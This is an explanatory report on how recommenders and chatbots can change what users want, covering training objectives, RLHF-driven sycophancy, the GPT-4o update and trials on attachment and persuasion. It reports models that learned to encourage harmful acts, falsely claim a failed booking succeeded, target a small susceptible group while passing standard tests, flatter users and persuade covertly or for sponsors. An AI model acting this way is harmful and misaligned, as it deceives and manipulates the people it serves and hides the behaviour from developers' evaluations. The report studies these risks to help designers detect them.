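The reverse also holds, and Carroll and colleagues prove it for a simple class of cases in which the person has two possible reward functions and can't go back after changing. If the average score per step after the change can be higher than the best average without it, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon. A larger initial penalty only delays the point at which the change gives the higher total score. If Bob's first exposure scored −10,000 instead of −100, with everything else the same, exposure would still give the higher total from the 113th step.

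With clickbait, by contrast, a longer planning horizon can discourage harmful influence. A user who trusts a feed will click on a lurid headline, so clickbait initially scores higher than ordinary news. But the article disillusions the user, and later recommendations score lower. A system that looks only one step ahead serves the clickbait because it doesn't count that later loss. A system with a longer horizon would serve news, at least until the final step, when there are no later scores to consider. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

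Shortening the horizon can therefore remove the incentive to convert Bob but create one to serve clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is safe in general, and they found flaws in all eight alternative objectives they compared.

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) raised these concerns earlier about recommenders. It argues that recommenders with long horizons have an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy, and that those with short horizons can still shift preferences in unwanted ways. It proposed using records of past use to predict those shifts before releasing a system. Recommenders that kept shifts within a range believed to be safe still generated engagement, and they avoided tactics such as making users more predictable. Kasirzadeh and Evans studied the same incentive in *User Tampering in Reinforcement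 Learning Recommender Systems* (2023). This early work relied on simulated users, so it is better evidence of what such objectives reward than of how real feeds have affected people.

### Asking for a verdict after the answer has had its effect

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

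People read the answers before comparing them, so an answer that flatters or misleads them has already influenced them by the time they judge it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare standard RLHF to an objective they call "final reward", in which the person as they are at the end scores everything that came before.

In Bob's case, if the system does nothing, Bob stays in his natural state and gives it a score of 10. If it shows him conspiracy content, he is already a conspiracy theorist when he scores that choice, and he gives it 100. The early loss disappears because his earlier self, who would have objected, doesn't score the choice. The system now gets a higher score for exposing him even if it plans only one step ahead.

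The comparison is limited because a paid rater who reads two answers and moves on hardly has time to develop a new taste, and is usually not the eventual user. An answer can still change the rater's mood or beliefs in a minute, and the DR-MDP includes those in a person's cognitive state. So ordinary RLHF gives more reason to expect flattery than a slow change in how Dana feels about her friends. That slow change is a bigger worry when Dana herself gives the ratings over many weeks.

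Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns raters' fondness for agreement into a more sycophantic model. In their analysis, training changes how often the model gives each of the answers it could already have given:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage of training, $r$ is the score from the reward model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high scores.

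Suppose a user states a false belief, the untrained model would agree with it 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, it agrees 76% of the time. If the reward model scored corrections higher instead, the same training would make the model less sycophantic. Training changes the agreement rate less when the model is confident of the facts. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to less than 3% with $\beta = 1$.

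Under light training, the result depends on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up considered. The gaps can come from the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites earlier research on existing comparison data, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. A designer can check for a gap with little effort before training the chatbot, by giving the reward model pairs of agreeing and correcting answers and comparing the scores.

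### Training on users' own ratings

Companies can collect users' ratings for free and use them to fit a chatbot more closely to the people who use it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on such ratings might produce. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training made well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely. The researchers then collected ratings for the new version and trained it again.

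Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation they tried:

- In therapy-style chats, users longed to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings for support. The model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking.
- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.
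- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good time and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

The advice chats come closest to Bob's case, because changing what users decided to do raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup was unrealistic, since it assumed that users who took the harmful action would enjoy it.

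Because it was also unrealistic to assume that every user would reward harmful encouragement, the researchers reran the therapy chats with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions suggested that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also targeted these users when the descriptions left this out. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would probably have missed the targeting.

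The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training data, even as 75% of the total, didn't reduce the harm by much. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking chats, the model trained with this filter stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the manipulative models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, these models scored the same as the original. Adding safety data could even improve the test scores while the harmful behaviour continued.

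Williams and colleagues built their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do so, or whether any company has trained a model like this by accident. It does show that training can produce a model that finds and exploits a small group of such users, even when nobody instructs it to. The problem also appeared in larger models, with Google's Gemma 2 showing it at sizes up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues expected more manipulation in longer conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no clear increase.

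### The GPT-4o update

Six months later, a milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

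OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives unusual detail about what changed in training. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

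The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version. Users seemed to like the new model. But the test relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new training signal, so the model was likely to do well on it whatever the signal had taught it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy to confirm their impression, and it released the update because users had responded well.

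OpenAI can't say how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings alone, and its account doesn't show that the update altered what anyone wanted in the few days it was live. The account also doesn't report any targeting of susceptible users like that in Williams and colleagues' simulation. But even a small susceptible group would matter at this scale. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 2% of that is ten million.

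### Flattery that people rate highly

Experiments with people show why these ratings are a risky target. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which most outside judges thought they were in the wrong, and read one reply about it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The replies either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done.

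After the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot considered themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the other chatbot, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling people a reply came from an AI didn't protect them, and neither did making it sound less human. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

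The replies that left people less inclined to make up with someone also got better ratings, so a company that trained on those ratings would teach its chatbot to give more replies like them. We would expect this pattern if the replies had already influenced people by the time they rated them. But the experiments don't show that people gave higher ratings because the chatbot had changed their minds, since most of us enjoy being agreed with even when our minds haven't changed.

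The study's comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, so part of the gap may reflect how unpleasant that was. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to take neutral replies as support. They also measured only whether people intended to return, not whether they did. Still, people became less willing to repair a relationship after a single conversation, and that willingness is close to what Dana has lost.

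### What newer models show

Most of the models in these experiments are now old, and developers have had over a year since the GPT-4o episode to fix the problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports tests of 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Another model counted the points each answer made for and against what the user was considering. Each model gave more supporting points than opposing ones on average, and there was no significant trend over time.

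Some plans deserve more support than criticism, so that count doesn't prove that every answer was too kind. Stronger evidence comes from cases where the answer should stay the same. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) tested five versions of a prompt about dementia care, with increasing social pressure to agree, and scored the answers against seven criteria. From the first version to the last, GPT-5's score fell from 7.0 to 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.2 to 3.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 5.4 to 1.6.

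Designers can't assume that a new model will be less sycophantic than the last. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose slightly, from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in version 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in version 3.0.

Older tests can also make current models look better than they are. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reports a sycophancy rate of 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. The researchers concluded that the tests had become too easy to show differences between these models. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% on every test, but it is one of the models whose dementia advice got worse under pressure.

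All of these tests measure how models behave. They can't show whether training still rewards changing users, because developers may be suppressing the behaviour by other means. To find out, someone has to examine the training objective.

### Warning signs in an objective

Each of the signs below is a reason to examine a system more closely before release. None proves that the system changes its users, because training may never produce the behaviour that the target would reward.

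- **A changed user would score higher.** For Dana's chatbot, compare the expected score from a user who still phones friends with the score from one who has stopped. If the second is higher, work out how many conversations it would take to recover any early loss.
- **The score comes only from behaviour.** Clicks, minutes and return visits can rise for good or bad reasons. Look for some measure of benefit that doesn't depend on use.
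- **People judge the system straight after it has influenced them.** Check whether they would give the same rating a week later, or after hearing the other side of the argument.
- **The horizon hides a cost or rewards a long campaign.** Ask what the system could gain by slowly changing a user, and also what harm would fall just outside the period it counts.
- **The system can recognise the people who rate it.** Memory and user profiles make targeting possible, so examine conversations with the users who seem most dependent, as well as the average.
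- **The release test uses the same signals as training.** If both rely on users' ratings, add a test that can fail a model its users love.

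## Measuring whether use has changed what people want

Dana's chatbot may not have changed what she wants, even if its training target rewards changing users. A preference shift is the difference between what she wants now and what she would want now if she had never used the chatbot. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what she would want in that case. In the spring she preferred phoning her friends, and six weeks later she preferred the chatbot, but this doesn't show that the chatbot caused the change.

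### The Dana who never used it

Suppose Dana rates how much she would like to phone a friend after a bad day, from 0 to 100. Her shift on any given date is

$$\text{shift} = Y_{\text{with}} - Y_{\text{without}}$$

Here $Y_{\text{with}}$ is the rating she gives, and $Y_{\text{without}}$ is the rating she would have given on the same date without the chatbot. If her rating falls from 70 to 50 over six weeks, the chatbot may not have caused the whole drop. Her friends may have taken busier jobs, for example. If her rating would have fallen to 60 anyway, the shift is only 10 points. A before-and-after comparison can also miss a shift entirely. If she and her friends were growing closer and her rating would have risen to 80 without the chatbot, but it stayed at 70, the chatbot lowered it by 10 points.

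Usage logs can't show on their own whether use has changed what people want. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that when someone keeps choosing the same thing, the choice may reflect a preference they already had, the effect of earlier exposure, or both. A user's next message to an assistant may partly result from the assistant's last reply. If someone becomes isolated while using an assistant, the isolation may be causing the use rather than the reverse. People who dislike a product also stop appearing in its logs, so the remaining users look fonder of it every month even if nobody's feelings have changed.

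Researchers deal with this by assigning people to groups at random. Large groups should then be much alike at the start, so researchers can use the average in one to estimate what would have happened to the other. This method measures the average shift but not Dana's own. Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide a harmed minority, but also that searching through subgroups produces unreliable findings unless researchers design the analysis well.

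Random assignment still leaves open what "without the chatbot" should mean. Each possible baseline answers a different question:

| Dana with her chatbot, compared with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Dana six weeks earlier | How much she has changed, whatever the cause |
| Similar people who use no chatbot | The effect of the product as a whole |
| Similar people who use a colder version | The effect of its warmth |
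| Similar people who talk to a person instead | How a chatbot's effect differs from that of human company |

The month-long trials had no group randomly assigned to go without AI, so their results are more useful to a designer comparing two versions of a product than to a regulator considering a ban. The regulator needs to know the effect of the product as a whole.

### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

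In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to exchange text messages with one or the other for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, participants chose whom they would like to talk to the next time they had such an experience. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

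It is tempting to read this gap of nearly 25 points as the pull of five minutes with an AI, but the participants' first choices suggest otherwise. About 68% of the people who went on to talk to an AI had asked for one in the first place, so the conversation raised that share by only two or three points. About 62% of the people who went on to talk to a human had also asked for an AI, and in their case the share fell by about 17 points. Most of the gap therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do it again. (The split is approximate, because the wording of the question changed slightly and the researchers moved people to the AI group when no human partner was free.)

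Participants' ratings help explain this. People who talked to a stranger found them 1.2 points less judgmental, on a seven-point scale, than they had expected. People who talked to an AI found it about one point more supportive than they had expected. People who had wanted a human but got an AI rated its support afterwards as highly as people who had wanted an AI rated it beforehand. Both groups seem to have learned that they had underrated the kind of partner they talked to.

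Participants also chose between an AI and a stranger, while Dana is choosing between an AI and two old friends. They answered straight after the conversation.

### A month of daily conversations

The same paper's 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, addresses some of these weaknesses. Its 981 participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly gave some of them personal topics and others non-personal ones, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The question didn't specify a stranger, so people could have friends or relatives in mind. They could also tick several answers, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

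| Topic of the conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group is the baseline. Its members used ChatGPT just as regularly and answered the same surveys, and their preferences hardly changed. If we subtract their small changes, personal conversations raised the share choosing an AI by about 13 points and lowered the share choosing a human by about 9. Open-ended conversations, which are closest to ordinary use, raised the first share by about 11 points and lowered the second by about 4, though the 4-point fall could easily be due to chance. Many of these people seem to have become willing to talk to an AI without becoming less willing to talk to humans,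 whereas Dana has become less willing to talk to humans.

All of these figures come from what people said they would choose, and nobody tracked whom they turned to. The trial also lost or excluded most of those who enrolled, 2,539 people in all, largely because they missed daily tasks or surveys. The results therefore describe people willing to keep up a daily conversation for a month. The final survey came on the last day, so it can't show whether the preference lasted after the daily conversations stopped.

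*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that, in the same trial, there was no significant effect of topic, or of text versus voice, on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. Perhaps preferences change before behaviour does, and a month was too short for the other changes to appear. Or perhaps ticking "chatbot" on a survey takes no effort, and few people act on it.

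The later analysis also found that the more often the chatbot validated a participant's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose an AI at the end. The odds nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in validation. This can't show whether validation caused the shift, because people who confide more give a chatbot more feelings to validate. Finding out would require randomly varying the chatbot's behaviour.

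### When liking falls and wanting rises

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with a technique that works inside the model. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model towards a particular manner:

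$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the original activations, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\lambda$ is the dose. To find $v$, Kirk and colleagues used thousands of pairs of replies. One reply in each pair encouraged a relationship with the user, for example through jokes, claims to have feelings or personal disclosures, and the other was distant. They adjusted $v$ until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. They then applied five doses, from −1 (the coldest) to +1 (the warmest), to Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. A dose of 0 leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

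The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be warm or cold, because participants could have told an instructed model to stop. In simulated conversations where a user asked for a different manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while even strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned the dose, the subject (emotional matters or British policy), and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

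Kirk and colleagues looked for a separation between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the pull to seek it again. The two normally go together, but smokers can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants had tired a little of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. A developer who ran only a one-day test would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth.

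Signs of wanting, by contrast, were stronger with the warm versions. Each week participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster, although much of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. At the end, people who had used a warm version rated their chance of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher than people who had used a cold one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In the single-session trial, warmth made no detectable difference to this answer a month later, so repeated use seems to matter.

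Kirk and colleagues also measured wanting without relying on self-report, by letting participants choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. But participants weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, partly because surprisingly many said goodbye to the coldest version. The evidence that warmth increases wanting is therefore mainly self-reported. The comparison between one session and a month is weaker still, because the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

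In the month-long trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues report one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one. Together with their odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of people with warm versions and 21% with cold ones showed the pattern, so most of those who showed it with a warm version would have done so with a cold one too. Some of them may show it only because weekly ratings are noisy. The effect was larger for people who had both a warm AI and emotional conversations, with one additional case for every 11.

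Warmth lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month. The warm and cold groups ended with the same emotional health and nearly the same social health. People who discussed emotional matters finished with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Liking and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of about +0.5 and fell when the AI became effusive. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and placed the typical 2025 model at about +0.3. Ordinary assistants were therefore already fairly close to the most effective dose, at least judging by a single reply to each test message.

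Wanting in this sense is still a first-order preference. Someone can want an AI more while enjoying it less and not mind being that way, just as some smokers don't wish to quit.

### Five days of relationship advice

Dana's chatbot remembers her, which might make it more influential. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), tested this with 992 people who discussed relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

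Repeated use mattered more than personalisation. Over time, all three groups felt closer to the AI and found it more competent and useful, and neither kind of personalisation significantly sped up the growth in closeness. By the end, participants were also more accepting of people seeking advice, care or friendship from a chatbot, or telling it intimate things. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that memory had little effect on how much people liked the AI, although it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend. Switching off memory may therefore do very little to prevent attachment.

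In the finding closest to Dana's case, participants became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice if their AI wasn't personalised or if it remembered past conversations. Comfort with asking friends and experts held steady in the group with questionnaire profiles. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that draws on collected facts feels more like a machine, and so is harder to treat as a substitute for a person. They didn't test that explanation, and the difference between groups was clear only for experts.

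Everyone in this study used AI. Using a chatbot might have caused the fall in comfort, but spending five days thinking about strained relationships and poor boundaries could also put someone off asking friends for advice. A comparison group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would help to separate these explanations.

### Changed beliefs and changed wants

A person can switch from friends to a chatbot because they have come to want something different, or because they now believe the chatbot is better at giving them what they always wanted. Suppose Dana has always wanted to be understood, and she now prefers the chatbot because she thinks it understands her better than her friends do. One could test this explanation by changing her belief. If she learned that the chatbot tells nearly everyone that their feelings make sense, and she went back to phoning her friends, her preference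 had depended mostly on that belief. If she accepted that the chatbot didn't understand her better and still preferred it, a deeper want may have changed, or she may have other reasons for liking it.

The remedy depends on whether people's beliefs have changed or what they enjoy has changed. Accurate information can correct a false belief, but it may not restore someone's enjoyment of phone calls. A belief needs no correction if it is true, as it may be for people who discover that strangers are kinder than they thought.

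Experiments on persuasion mostly concern beliefs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters moved people's views on British policy questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limited version made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with the amount of persuasion, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. This looks more like influence on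 what people believe about a policy than on what they want it to achieve.

The same researchers tested whether AI could get people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Neither effect lasted well. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. About four and a half months after the first chance to donate, the researchers offered another and could no longer detect any effect. A conversation can apparently change a choice without making people much more inclined to repeat it.

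### Covert argument over eight weeks

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied influence that users hadn't asked for. They built an assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly for twelve weeks, the first four of which were for getting used to it. During the last eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

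Eight weeks of covert argument shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote about a $1,500 monthly payment, those shifts amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Another reason is that a passing remark in a conversation about rent is much weaker than a full argument. The estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded.

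The timing of the measurements also makes the open conversation look more effective by comparison. Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last encountered the argument days or weeks earlier. If the 21 points faded at the rate that Hackenburg and colleagues observed, only about 3 would remain some months later. This is only a rough guide because the issues and countries differ, but it suggests that the lasting difference between the methods is much smaller than the difference between the headline figures.

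Users in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else. A company that used the covert approach on a political question would risk annoying its customers for little gain.

These results are less reassuring about companion chatbots. An assistant can discuss basic income only when the subject comes up, but Dana turns to her chatbot every time she has a bad day. Each conversation gives her more practice in doing so, even if the chatbot never argues that chatbots are better than friends. She is also unlikely to find it biased and leave, because the conversations that may be changing her are what she came for.

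### Steering what people buy

Shopping offers a harder test than a survey because people get what they choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a large catalogue. They had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

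| How participants searched | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Books were marked as sponsored at random, so sponsored books were no better on average than the others. The gap between 22.4% and 61.2% must therefore come from the chatbot's persuasion, which changed what nearly two in five people chose. Labels didn't significantly reduce the effect, and fewer than one in four people facing an unlabelled persuasive chatbot reported any bias. The result held across five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Separate work by Tang and Shin, *You probably wouldn't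 notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), also concludes that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising.

Most of these readers presumably wanted a good book all along, and the chatbot influenced their view of which book that was. But Salvi and colleagues added a step that comes close to testing whether people stood by their choice. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and about a third kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and the purpose of the experiment, and let everyone decide again.

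In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 1.2 points in the ordinary search group, which could be chance. So a few people rejected their choice once they knew how they had come to make it, but most did not. The test could miss people who resented the steering, because the alternative was a dollar rather than the book they would have picked without it. They could still reasonably decide that a free book was worth more than a dollar.

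### Questions nobody put to the participants

The trials give fairly good evidence that personal conversations with an AI make people more willing to have such conversations again, and that a warm manner in the AI adds to this. They don't establish that ordinary users become addicted. Researchers haven't agreed on what addiction to AI would be. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, reviewed studies of "problematic" AI use and found that the field had grown quickly without a common framework. Two surveys can report very different numbers of dependent users just because they define dependence differently. The Reddit entries that Shen and colleagues collected have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the users' distress the chatbots caused.

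It is also unclear how long the shifts last. In the 28-day trial and in Kirk and colleagues' month-long one, participants gave their final answers while they were still using the AI, so neither shows whether the new preference carried over into life without it, which economists such as Bowles would want to know. The effects of a persuasive conversation fade quickly, so a survey three months after people stopped using the AI would be valuable, as would a record of whom they called.

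Hardly any of these measures would register Dana's complaint, and this is their largest gap. The survey in the 28-day trial did not distinguish people who were relieved to have found a place to talk from people who wished they still wanted to call a friend. Separation distress is ambiguous in the same way, since a person can miss an AI and be glad to be rid of it. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed taking part, but people can enjoy an experience and dislike what it has done to their habits. Akbulut and colleagues did ask about regret and found no difference between their groups, but they asked only about information people had shared and decisions they had made during the study. They didn't ask whether people minded feeling less comfortable about turning to their friends.

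## Finding out whether users reject the change

A designer who needs to know whether users mind a change in what they want could look for the answer in several ways:

| Method | Example for Dana's chatbot | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | "After a bad day, you now usually want to talk to the chatbot. Do you wish you wanted this less, wish you wanted it more, like things as they are, or have no view?" | Whether she approves of the want itself |
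| Ask about her ideal self | "Imagine yourself a year from now, living as you would like to. After a bad day, whom do you want to talk to?" | Which want she would like to have in future |
| Ask again later | "Three weeks on, how do you feel about wanting to talk to the chatbot after a bad day?" (without showing her first answer) | Whether her view lasts |
| Offer a limit | "Would you like these chats to close at 10 p.m., with no way to reopen them until morning? What is the most you would pay for this each month?" | What she would give up to change her behaviour |
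| Look for regret | A question to ask of the transcript: "Does she say, without prompting, that she wishes she hadn't turned to the chatbot, or didn't want to?" | What bothers her enough to mention |

The limits Dana sets and the regret Dana expresses are only indirect evidence of a higher-order preference. But Dana gives something up by setting a limit, and nobody prompted the regret, so both are harder to dismiss as politeness.

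### Asking people what they want to see

Companies that survey their users usually ask about content rather than desires. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well an engagement algorithm matches what people say they want to see. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

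Participants judged the algorithm's tweets angrier than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They also found them more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24, and felt worse about the other political side after reading them. Asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

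Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on people's answers, keeping the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see out of their twenty or so. This feed was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's. Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced the attacks without losing tweets from the other side.

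Nobody used the simulated feed, and half of its small pool of tweets came from the engagement algorithm. People might have picked civil tweets from their opponents if they'd had more to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

The survey asked only about first-order preferences. Someone can want to see tweets that mock the other party but wish they didn't enjoy them. Milli and colleagues cite a separate survey in which American adults said that platforms amplify hostile content and should not. If a person holds that view and keeps choosing attacks on the other party, a designer would have to ask which attitude the person would rather act on.

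### Describing an ideal self

When asked about their ideals, people often report a large gap between what they do and what they would like to do. Allcott and colleagues note in a brief for Brookings (2026) that social media and smartphone use are among the activities for which people most often report self-control problems. To find out whether people also object to the desire itself, a designer has to ask what their ideal self wants, as in Dana's example.

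Even then, users give up nothing by answering, and few people would describe an ideal self who confides in software. A designer can make the question harder by including the drawbacks and asking, "Would you still want to be someone who phones friends first if they were often busy or gave worse advice?" Dana may say yes. If she hesitates, she probably admired that ideal more than she intended to live by it.

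The question should also be concrete. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who had said how much they valued seven qualities in AI answers, such as being factual or creative, and had then rated 29,347 answers. People who valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants thought were strong on it. But their stated priorities did little to predict which features of the text they rewarded. The feature they rewarded most was length, which the survey had not mentioned.

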